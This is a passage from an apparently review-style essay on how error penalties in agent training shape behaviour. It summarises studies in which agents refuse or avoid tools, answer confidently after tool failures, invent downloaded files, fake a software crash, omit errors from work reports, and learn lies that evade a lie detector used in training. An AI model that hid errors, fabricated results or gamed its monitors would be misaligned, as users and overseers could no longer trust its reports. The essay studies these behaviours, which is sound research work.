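A penalty of 1 nearly halved wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points, but it also reduced right answers by 19 points. The increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about 7.6 times as bad as a right answer is good.

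### Agents that stop using tools

For an agent, declining can mean answering from memory instead of running a search or some code. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it learns when they help. The threshold above makes this plausible, since an untrained agent's calls often fail, but it is not a measured result.

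Agents can also learn to avoid tools without a penalty. In *MENTOR* (2025), small models did so when trained with only an outcome reward. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) suggests one reason. When several attempts at a question used a tool, all of them failed about 40% of the time, compared with about 25% when the attempts didn't use one. If every attempt in a group fails, the model gets no signal about which tool call was better. Developers therefore need to compare a penalized agent with an unpenalized one before attributing tool avoidance to the penalty.

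### Learning from first-attempt successes

Developers can also narrow an agent's behaviour through the examples they choose. In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models to solve physics puzzles. In PHYRE, the model places a ball so that another ball reaches a target. In I-PHYRE, it times a series of actions so that all the red balls drop out of the scene. The model gets up to ten attempts at each puzzle and can see its earlier failures.

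The researchers fine-tuned one version on solutions that worked the first time and another on an equal number of runs that often included several attempts before the solution. The table gives the share of puzzles the 7-billion-parameter model solved, along with the results of choosing actions at random.

| Training | PHYRE, first attempt | PHYRE, within ten | I-PHYRE, first attempt | I-PHYRE, within ten |
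|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.5% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 53.3% |
| No extra training | 0.7% | 10.1% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| First-attempt successes | 13.2% | 29.1% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Several attempts | 3.7% | 36.1% | 12.2% | 50.0% |

The model trained on first-attempt successes started better on both sets but finished worse. On I-PHYRE, it did not improve over nine further attempts. The untrained model did not improve either, so the clean examples did not cause the plateau. Training on them did not remove it, much as clean demonstrations left recovery unchanged in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

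Random actions solved slightly more I-PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts than either fine-tuned model did. Variety alone evidently helps a lot when attempts carry no penalty and many different actions work. On PHYRE, where few actions work, the model trained on several attempts solved more than three times as many puzzles as random actions did, and to do so it had to use information from its failures as well as avoid repeating them.

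The comparison is imperfect because a systematic search produced the first-attempt solutions, while stronger models produced the longer runs. Training on the longer runs may have helped more because of the reasoning in them than because of the failures. Neither version included penalties, so the result is more direct evidence about filtering than about penalties. Reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no separate penalty for failed attempts did far better than either, solving 86.7% of I-PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts.

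### Penalties that preserve variety

The best evidence against the worry that penalties discourage exploration comes from experiments on math problems. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only by rewarding its right answers and another only by penalizing its wrong ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a large set of competition problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

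| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (group relative) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On both tests, penalties alone raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as the full method did. On MATH, they also preserved the original model's full range, while rewards alone narrowed it. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to two or three problems, so the MATH results are stronger evidence.

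Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training changes the score of each possible next token. If the model wrote token y with probability π_y and training penalizes it, the score of y falls in proportion to π_y(1 − π_y), and the score of every other token v rises in proportion to π_v π_y. The probability taken from the mistake therefore goes mainly to alternatives that were already likely.

An agent about to name a release might give probability 0.6 to the newest one, which will fail, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two older ones that would both work. Penalizing the newest changes the three scores by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, so the scores of both working releases rise. If the agent instead tries the release it gave probability 0.3 and earns a reward, the changes are −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, so the score of the other working release falls.

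The same arithmetic explains why penalties led to refusals in Reinforced Hesitation. Penalizing a wrong answer raises the score of every alternative, which there included "I don't know". Other wrong answers incur a penalty when the model gives them, but a refusal never does, so probability builds up on refusing. Zhu and colleagues gave their models no such reward for declining, and the models could escape the penalty only by finding a right answer.

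A follow-up paper, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), found the same benefit for programming. It studied tasks where a check can prove a program wrong but can't prove it right. Its method penalizes programs that fail the check and never directly rewards those that pass. Given 512 attempts at each CodeContests problem, a model trained this way solved 67.0%, compared with 51.1% for the original model and 48.5% for one trained with group relative optimization. But given a single attempt, it solved only 26.9%, compared with 37.2% for the group relative model.

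Some of the gap at 512 attempts may instead come from errors in the check. About a fifth of the original model's programs that passed it on CodeContests were still wrong, and the group relative method rewards such programs. But the low score on a single attempt matters for agents, because a user who lets an agent manage a mailbox wants the first attempt to work. Wide variety is useful only when someone can run many attempts and pick a good one.

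Xu, He and colleagues also scale each penalty by the share of attempts in the group that passed the check. If 4 of 16 pass, the penalty has a quarter of its full weight, and if none pass, it has no weight. They argue that a penalty discourages a mistake without showing the model what to do instead, so when every attempt has failed, the model may move to new mistakes. In their tests, the scaled penalty did better than unscaled ones on the kind of problem used in training and on other sets.

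### Penalizing a whole run

Most steps in an agent's failed run may be sound. *Terminal-World* tested the effect of penalizing every step in such a run during fine-tuning. The study trained models on about 5,700 runs by a teacher model, about 3,400 of which had failed, and varied only the data or how it treated the failures. The scores are for single attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

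| Treatment | Runs used | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Imitate a smaller set | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Drop failed runs | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Penalize failed runs | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

Penalizing the failed runs gave the worst score at both sizes. The study's explanation is that the penalty suppressed the many correct intermediate steps in those runs along with the errors. This is reasonable, but penalizing the runs did worse than dropping them by only one task at each size. The larger and more secure finding is that imitating the failed runs worked better than either penalizing or dropping them.

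Zhu and colleagues also penalized whole responses, so that alone cannot explain why their penalties helped. Their model was penalized for answers it had written itself, and it also wrote correct answers that shared many of the same steps. In group relative training, those successes offset the penalty on the shared steps. *Terminal-World* penalized runs written by a teacher, including steps that the student might rarely have taken. If the study used the ordinary fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, the push against a step would also not weaken as the step became unlikely, whereas it does in Zhu and colleagues' formula.

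### Which penalties narrow behaviour

The results are consistent if the effect of a penalty depends on what else the model can do. Penalizing a model's own wrong answers preserves variety in its answers when its only alternative is to try another one, but narrows its behaviour when it can avoid the penalty by not trying. Larger penalties narrow it more.

Agents nearly always have such an escape, since they can stop early, hand the task back or fill a run with commands that can't fail. Reinforced Hesitation is therefore probably a better guide to their behaviour than the mathematics experiments. A small penalty should still leave most useful probes worthwhile, especially if it spares first failures and the steps that repair them. Precise targeting doesn't guarantee success, however, since CLEANER's training with negative examples collapsed. The riskiest choices are a large fixed penalty for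 every failed command and a penalty spread over a whole failed run, because both also punish the steps an agent takes to find out what is wrong.

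## Not noticing an error, not reporting it and hiding it

An agent that loses reward for errors can respond by not trying, or by leaving its errors out of its reports. The second response should worry developers more because it makes the agent look more reliable than it is. But an omission alone is weak evidence of hiding, because agents also leave out errors that they didn't notice or weren't asked to report.

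### Three explanations for one report

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests and reports that they all pass. The test output ends with "80 passed", but an earlier line reads "40 skipped".

The agent may not have noticed the skipped tests, meaning that the line was in its context but did not affect what it did or wrote. It may have noticed them but had no habit of reporting such things and no instruction to do so. Or it may have withheld them to avoid a consequence of reporting them, such as a lower reward, which is the only one of these cases that counts as concealment.

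The report is the same in every case, so an evaluator has to change the circumstances and see which change corrects it.

| State of the agent | What should correct the report | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Did not register the error | Making the error obvious | Making it cheaper to report errors |
| Registered it, had no habit or instruction to report it | Asking about errors, or giving them a place in the report | Making it cheaper to report errors |
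| Withheld it because of the cost | Removing the cost, or making discovery certain | Making the error more obvious |

These tests can give misleading results. Asking the agent to list skipped tests prompts it to reread the output, where it may notice them for the first time. The request may also suggest that the user won't mind skipped tests, which would make reporting them seem less risky.

Even if an agent said something it believed to be false, that would not show that it meant to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls such a statement a "knowing falsehood", distinguishes it from deceptive intent, and acknowledges that even a model's beliefs are difficult to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models often state falsehoods without trying to mislead anyone. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sensibly counts withholding information as deceptive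 only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it made false claims is of limited use for detecting deliberate deception. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats the false claims that an agent later acknowledges as a lower bound on such deception, but an agent may recognize a falsehood only when it rereads its own words. Agents also confess too readily. In 2,768 transcripts, the agent admitted to a falsehood although an automated scorer had found none, and a second check upheld only 795 of these admissions.

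### An empty result and a plausible number

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes runs in which an agent searches a file for a drug dose, finds nothing, and still reports a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The log contains "Dose found: None" or "Extracted value: None" before the agent gives its answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent often knows it lacks the information.

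The log shows that the agent had the information it needed for an honest report, but not why it wrote something else. A model that has learned to end every task with an answer would produce the same log, even if it faced no penalty for admitting failure.

Empty results can also be ambiguous. A search for overdue bills may return nothing because there are none or because the search failed, and an agent that reports "no overdue bills" in the second case has misread the result. Ordinary software makes this mistake too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic programs, so the diagnostics returned empty output, which was recorded as normal.

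The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model correctly answered 491 but did not mention the discrepancy, so the user did not learn that the tool was faulty.

The researchers examined the case with a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the translation indicated that the model had already worked out the answer and was attending to that instead of the tool's result. If so, the omission is closer to not noticing the error than to hiding it.

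### When a repaired mistake needs reporting

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a repaired mistake that an agent left out of its reports. The agent was fixing a bug in pytest, a program for testing software, and tried to check how the tests behaved without its changes. It backed up its changed files and restored the originals, but a shell error stopped the command before any test ran. The agent put its changes back and ran the comparison successfully. Its reports included the comparison's results but not the failed attempt.

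Most users would not mind this omission, because the attempt left no trace and the final comparison was sound. In another run, on the web framework Django, the agent found that its work could cause a server error instead of a normal logout when someone with certain types of custom user account changed their password and then visited the site from another device. The reports did not convey this either, and a user deciding whether to release the software would want to know it.

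The researchers' instructions for rating importance give the top rating to information whose absence could change the user's instructions or judgment, the middle one to information that helps explain progress, and the lowest to trivial detail. By this standard, an agent should report a repaired mistake if it had a lasting effect, if its cause could recur, or if omitting it would make the report misleading. In the installation example, the agent doesn't need to report the failed command but should report the pinned version, because the project now depends on an older release. An agent should always report that it deleted a file and restored a day-old backup, but it can leave a retyped command in the log.

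When a user asks for a full account, even a small omission matters. But a developer who penalized every unreported slip would get long reports in which the important failures are hard to find.

Agents leave much out of their reports that they could supply when asked. Xu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 4,799 questions about what happened in 37 programming runs, covering facts, progress and risks as well as failures. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A model given only their reports answered 52.0% correctly, and one given the full record answered 92.7%. On questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, accuracy was still 36 percentage points lower with the reports than with the full record.

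This is consistent with agents having the information but not being in the habit of reporting it. It does not prove that explanation, because a question can draw an agent's attention to a detail it had overlooked. An agent that hid errors to gain reward might also answer honestly when no reward was at stake.

Just mentioning more events would not close the gap. Human annotators found that reports more often described something in too little detail than left it out, and adding a bare mention did not help readers answer the questions. Rewriting the reports at about the same length, with access to the full record, raised the score by about 8 points, so lack of space does not fully explain the gap.

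The harm from an inaccurate report depends on what the reader does next. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. The items were fine, and someone only had to correct the number. Another agent declared a project "All clean" after filtering a checking program's output down to a line showing how many files were checked. A later check found a formatting error. The second report does more damage because it gives the user a reason to stop checking.

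Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 real work reports. Several of their cases look like errors the agent had not noticed. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and wrongly told the user that the plugin should start normally. The agent had run the test but drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

### Eleven agents with broken tools

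Guo and colleagues tested 11 models on 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed. The tasks were of five types and covered fields such as medicine, economics and law. The users' requests were ordinary, and the researchers removed any wording that explicitly pressured the agent or warned it against making things up.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Average | Range across models |
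|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tools are broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answers without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no download tool, and a second task follows | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
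| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Agents also invented the missing document and saved it on the computer in 22.3% of runs in the fourth situation and 45.0% in the fifth. These cases are the hardest to excuse, because the agent passed off its own text as something it had downloaded. The count is lenient, since it excludes any file with a hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often invented documents in the fifth situation but consistently labelled them as synthetic, so it scored 0%.

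Guo and colleagues call all of this "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their formal definition requires only that the report indicate success when the run had failed, regardless of what the agent knew or why it wrote the report. Their rates therefore combine cases of not noticing an error, not reporting it and hiding it.

They then changed the instructions for three of the models. The table shows how often the agents failed to report the problem before and after each change.

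| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No second task after the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

Some of these agents may have had no way to report the failure, because a multiple-choice answer has no place for "I could not open the file". Guo and colleagues instead suspect that the format implicitly pressures the agent to comply. Removing the format would help in either case, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

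Even with explicit instructions, the agents failed to report the problem in a quarter to a half of runs, so a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation for these models. Removing the second task made agents more likely to admit that the download had failed but did not reduce the number of invented files.

### Failures with and without an error message

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly a tool's output showed that the tool had failed. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. The table shows the results for 688 questions under a typical business prompt.

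| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Data without the required field | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The tool marked only the first row as an error, and the model never responded dishonestly there. Admitting failure would have disappointed the user equally in every row, so if that disappointment drove the dishonesty, some should have appeared in the first row too. The result therefore points to missing information as the cause, since the model was less reliably honest when it had to infer the failure.

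The highest rates overstate the problem because repeating the tool's output as the answer counted as fabrication. "The current balance is [REDACTED]" would count, for example. That is a poor answer, but the user can see that something is wrong. The 8.1% rate for empty results is a better guide to how often an agent makes up an answer when a tool returns no data.

Across all kinds of failure, the rate ranged from about 10% under a neutral prompt to 25% under the prompt included with CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents. Sethi and colleagues examined nine such toolkits and found that no toolkit's prompt included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

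Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's output, without requiring a status line, reduced them only to 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the version of the instructions. They conclude that the model mainly needed a named alternative to answering.

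This is plausible, but the addition could also have helped the model recognize failures, not just report them. Although described as a single sentence, it runs to several lines and lists what counts as failure, including empty results and redacted values. Every tool call in the experiment also failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. A developer who adopted the status line would need to check how often it causes false alarms.

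*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests more closely what agents notice. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and the researchers made selected tool calls fail. Across 2,100 runs, the share that ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact ranged from 6% to 26%, depending on the agent. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum as revenue "across all rows".

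In one experiment that made the same tool call fail in different ways, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it refused access. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the operating system denied permission, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Such an instruction doesn't help if the agent hasn't noticed that data is missing.

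Kaynar and colleagues also argue that pressure from repeated failure does not cause agents to fabricate answers. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for agents that retried it at most once. This comparison is unfair because partial data never looks like a failure, so every run in which the tool returned partial data falls into the second group. When the tool refused access, the rate was 11–15% however often the agent retried, so repeated failure made agents neither more nor less likely to fabricate.

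A clear error message is evidently not always enough to make an agent report a failure. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the broken tools also returned error messages, but the agents still answered without reporting the failure 62.5% of the time. The settings may explain the difference. Sethi and colleagues used fictional data that a model could not know, and they allowed free-form answers. Guo and colleagues' agents could search the web or draw on what they already knew, and many had to answer in a fixed format.

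Agents miss many of their own errors on longer tasks. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on extending the same software over several stages and found that the agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

In eight weeks of running a personal assistant, Wu documented 22 failures that raised no alarm. In four of them, the system turned an error into plausible false output. In one of these, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where findings from a collection of notes should have gone. Another model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system sent to the user. The most important repair was to send the error messages to a separate channel.

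In another of the four, the model call failed, and a simple backup script presented leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had written it. A program with no beliefs or motives can therefore produce a misleading report. Wu estimates that people reading the output caught about 70% of the 22 failures. All 22 come from one person's system. Wu also selected failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the share would be lower among failures in general.

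### Rules that forbid the honest answer

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, looked for dishonesty under pressure. The study followed a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection would "die" unless the agent handed over information, and the agent replied with what looked like a software crash. When the user offered a password, the agent carried on normally. Rodríguez and colleagues say the agent invented the crash. They could not reproduce it in controlled experiments, though the agent invented other faults.

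In those experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help with a bill but was not allowed to open it. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Across nine levels, the researchers added instructions that ruled out honest options one by one.

At the first four levels, the agent invented no faults in 360 turns, even though one level added a threat to decommission it. Instead, it revealed data 62 times and stepped out of its role 26 times. It began inventing faults after the researchers removed the data and forbade it to leave its role. It blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer records system and a billing module, although its instructions described a customer records screen but no billing module or hand-off. It invented faults in six of eight 60-turn sessions. It did so in 14 of 240 turns at the sixth level and 71 of 240 at the eighth, where the rules also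 forbade it to retract anything.

Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing an agent withholding something because of the consequences of being honest. The agent had been given the rule that stopped it from helping, but it gave a different reason. The threat alone had no such effect, so the effect depended on whether the rules allowed any honest answer.

The set-up weakens this interpretation, though. Two of the early levels allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at such strategies, and later levels apparently kept these instructions. The eighth level also supplied fragments of error messages for the agent to complete. The agent could see only a loading symbol and did not know why the screen had stalled, so some of the explanations it invented may have been guesses. The operator also bears much of the responsibility for the agent's dishonesty, having forbidden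 every honest answer.

Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the agent the correct balance partway through. The agent used the figure if it had not yet invented anything, but ignored it after inventing faults in two or more turns. It may have done so because admitting the truth would then have meant contradicting itself. But language models also tend to continue a conversation in the way it has been going, and one trial per condition is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

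### Why none of this shows the effect of a penalty

The evidence that missing information affects honesty is stronger than the evidence that pressure does. Sethi et al. and Kaynar et al. kept the task the same and changed only what the tool returned, and the agents' honesty changed as a result. The pressure experiment used one model and changed several things at once. Missing information is also easier to fix, since a developer can make tools report their failures without retraining the model.

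We can learn little about training from either explanation. To show that a penalty caused concealment, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differed only in the penalty for reporting an error, then give them the same errors with the same evidence. These studies all used models that had already been trained and changed the prompts, tools or rules. A penalty in training could lead an agent to hide errors exactly as these agents did, but an agent that had never faced such a penalty could also behave this way.

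The researchers' explanations are therefore guesses. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents ignore tool failures because the failures carry no strong penalty. The second suggestion is almost the opposite of the worry that penalties cause hiding. The two ideas are compatible if they concern different penalties, since an agent penalized for ignoring a failure has a reason to report it, but an agent penalized whenever a failure appears has a reason not to.

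Differences between models suggest that developers can change this behaviour greatly. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 summarised coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing things in 84.8% of tests that called for an ability it lacked, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. The older models often made up the output of tools they did not have. But successive models also differ in their data, rewards and general ability, so we can't tell from these figures whether the newer ones notice more failures or have less reason to hide them.

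## When penalties make hiding an error pay

A penalty for errors gives an agent a reason to hide them only if it would lose less reward by hiding them than by admitting them, which simple arithmetic can show. Experiments on models that lied or cheated show that training can lead a model to the option that loses less reward, even if the model never works out which one that is.

### The price of an admission

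Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, restores a day-old backup and finishes the task. Its report can mention the lost day of work or leave it out. If the report mentions the loss, the agent loses c points of reward. If the report leaves it out, the agent loses p points, but only if a grader discovers the loss, which happens with probability d. Silence costs d × p on average, so admission pays only when

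c < d × p

If a grader deducts the same amount for an error whether the agent reports it or the grader finds it, staying silent has a lower expected penalty than reporting whenever discovery is uncertain. This is true even if the grader finds 95% of errors.

| Cost if admitted (c) | Cost if discovered (p) | Chance of discovery (d) | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
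| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Silence |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Silence |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Silence |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Admission |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Admission |

Regulators face the same problem with firms that pollute or break safety rules. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to an economic model in which the authority catches offenders only some of the time. They found that the authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and that those people bear less risk because their penalty is certain.

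A discount for self-reporting need not weaken deterrence much. If the fine for a discovered spill is $100,000 and inspectors discover one spill in four, a firm that keeps quiet expects to lose $25,000. A fine of $24,000 for a reported spill makes reporting cheaper than keeping quiet, but a spill still costs the firm almost as much as before. Similarly, a developer could set c just below d × p, and the agent would still have a reason to be careful with files.

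But d varies from one error to the next. Any grader can see a failed command in the log, but when restoring an old backup loses work, the user who did that work may be the only one who can see the loss. As d approaches zero, c must also approach zero for admitting the error to remain the agent's better option. Admissions are therefore most valuable for errors that are hard to detect, where even a small penalty for admitting them gives the agent a reason to stay silent.

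Raising p instead has a cost of its own, because graders sometimes accuse agents that did nothing wrong. If a grader wrongly finds a hidden error in a share f of clean runs, an agent with a clean run loses f × p on average. It would do better to confess to an imaginary error whenever c is less than that, unless the grader checks confessions. For agents to admit errors only when they have made them, the penalty must satisfy

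f × p < c < d × p

With p = 3, d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, any c between 0.15 and 1.5 works. If p rises to 30, c must be at least 1.5, which is a heavy penalty for telling the truth. If the grader ever makes false accusations, having no penalty for admission (c = 0) always gives agents a reason to confess to errors they didn't make. That may still suit a developer who would rather read a few false confessions than miss real errors.

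### Reaching the same result without a plan

The arithmetic treats d as fixed and assumes that the agent knows about its error, can estimate its chance of being caught and cares only about reward. Agents often don't know about their errors, as the experiments with partial data showed, and it isn't clear that they can estimate their chance of being caught or that they care only about reward.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour without the model ever considering whether the grader will catch it. Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed, earning 1 point each, but each loses the same day of work. The grader deducts 0.5 if it learns of the loss. Two reports mention the loss and two omit it, and the grader discovers one of the omissions. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and group relative training gives the attempts advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. The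 two silent reports average +0.58 and the two admissions −0.58, so training makes silence more likely.

Training can reinforce omissions only if the model sometimes makes them, and agents already leave a great deal out of their reports. The same limit could make concealment hard to undo. Once a model has stopped admitting errors, its groups of attempts contain no admissions to reinforce, so lowering c will then have little effect.

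A deployed agent usually earns no reward for its reports. If it still hides errors, that is because training made omission a habit, and an evaluator might find no sign of calculation in its reasoning. The omission would still count as concealment if the agent had the information to report the error, because the habit formed when reporting errors led to penalties.

### Training against a lie detector

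Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when training rewards undetected lies. They built a dataset of about 65,000 exchanges, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one exchange, an assistant for an entertainment app has access to an internal log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counted as deceptive only if the earlier text directly contradicted it.

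The experiment imitated a developer who can afford few careful reviewers. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie when they don't recognize it, perhaps because it makes the product look better. The developer therefore trains a lie detector on the model's internal activity, using a small set of replies labelled by careful reviewers, and sends them any reply the detector flags. The experiment simulated this process with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

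If the detector catches a fixed share d of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − d) − d on average. The truth earns more when

2(1 − d) − d < 1, or d > 1/3

This is the admission model with c = 1 and p = 3, since compared with an undetected lie, the truth earns 1 point less and a detected lie earns 3 points less.

The scores affected the model indirectly, through a simulated reviewer that chose between each pair of replies with probabilities set by their scores. The reviewer picked an undetected lie 73% of the time. For a detected lie, Cundy and Gleave give 5%, although their formula gives 12% with the scores they state. The difference hardly matters here, because the reviewer would prefer the truth on average once the detector caught about 34% of lies using the first figure, or 38% using the second.

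Cundy and Gleave then trained a reward model to predict these preferences and used it to score the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Under group relative training, Llama learned from its own replies, which is called on-policy training.

The trained model still lied when detection rates were well above one third. More than 85% of its replies were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. In one case, the detector caught 57% of lies, and 93% of the model's replies to a sample of 100 questions were lies. With a detector that caught 95%, the share was 8%.

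The one-third threshold fails because the trained model's lies are not typical of those in the collection. A detector that catches 70% of the lies in the collection may still miss almost every lie of a certain kind. The average lie then scores −0.1 points, but a lie of that kind scores nearly 2. A model trained on the scores of several of its own replies can learn to write little besides that kind. The trained models' lies almost always got past the detector used in their training.

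The same thing could happen to a grader that checks agents' reports. Suppose it catches 90% of unreported failed commands but only 10% of unreported data loss. If most errors are failed commands, its overall detection rate looks high. An agent trained against this grader can learn to report failed commands but conceal data loss. The developer would learn little from the grader's overall detection rate about the errors that matter most.

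### What kept the models honest

The type of training made a large difference. Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimization, an off-policy method that learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of from the model's own attempts. At realistic detection rates, fewer than 25% of the resulting replies were deceptive, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse.

A model trained this way can't experiment to find out which lies pass. Cundy and Gleave suggest that it mostly learns how often reviewers prefer lies in general. Their figures fit this. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, reviewers would have preferred the lie about 17% of the time, and the trained model lied in 15% of its replies. It was more honest than the on-policy models because it was worse at pursuing the reward, but it still lied too often to be trusted with incident reports.

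Another protection came from a common part of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for drifting from its starting version. The training maximizes

J = R − βD

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's replies have drifted and β sets how much drifting costs. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less.

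The starting model was fairly honest, so drifting towards lies had a price whether or not the detector caught them. A cost h for hiding an error, regardless of discovery, represents this roughly in the admission model. Admission then pays when

c < d × p + h

Suppose an agent receives the same penalty p whether it admits an error or is caught hiding one. If d is the chance of being caught and h is the reward the agent loses by hiding, then hiding is better for it only when (1 − d) × p is greater than h. With d = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the agent admits its errors when p is 0.3 but hides them when p is 1. A large penalty can therefore encourage hiding where a small one doesn't, a difference the simpler model leaves out. However, group relative training can magnify a small penalty enough to make hiding worthwhile.

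The protection also depends on the starting model, because a penalty for drifting from it preserves whatever habits it already has. If the starting model usually leaves errors out of its reports, the penalty makes it harder to train the model to be more forthcoming.

Changing the detector's threshold raised the share of lies it caught from about 68% to 91%, but it also raised false alarms from about 1 in 1,000 truthful replies to 1 in 100. For a developer, nine more reviews per thousand truthful replies is little extra work if it avoids the detection rates at which training produced mostly models that lied. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, off-policy training, a strong pull towards an honest starting model and a separate monitor not used in training.

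Some of this advice is hard to follow. Developers train agents on their own attempts because it usually works better, and Cundy and Gleave note that modern training of reasoning models uses ever smaller values of β. They also found that a reward model with access to the exact scores generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, so a more capable system may need a better detector to stay honest. Such detectors do seem to work better on larger models, though, and Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across the three model sizes they tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

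The experiment is also artificial in two relevant ways. The simulated reviewers followed a fixed rule that ignored whether a reply was useful. The model learned of the app's faulty recommendation from its instructions, so it was covering for an error it had read about and had no work of its own to repair.

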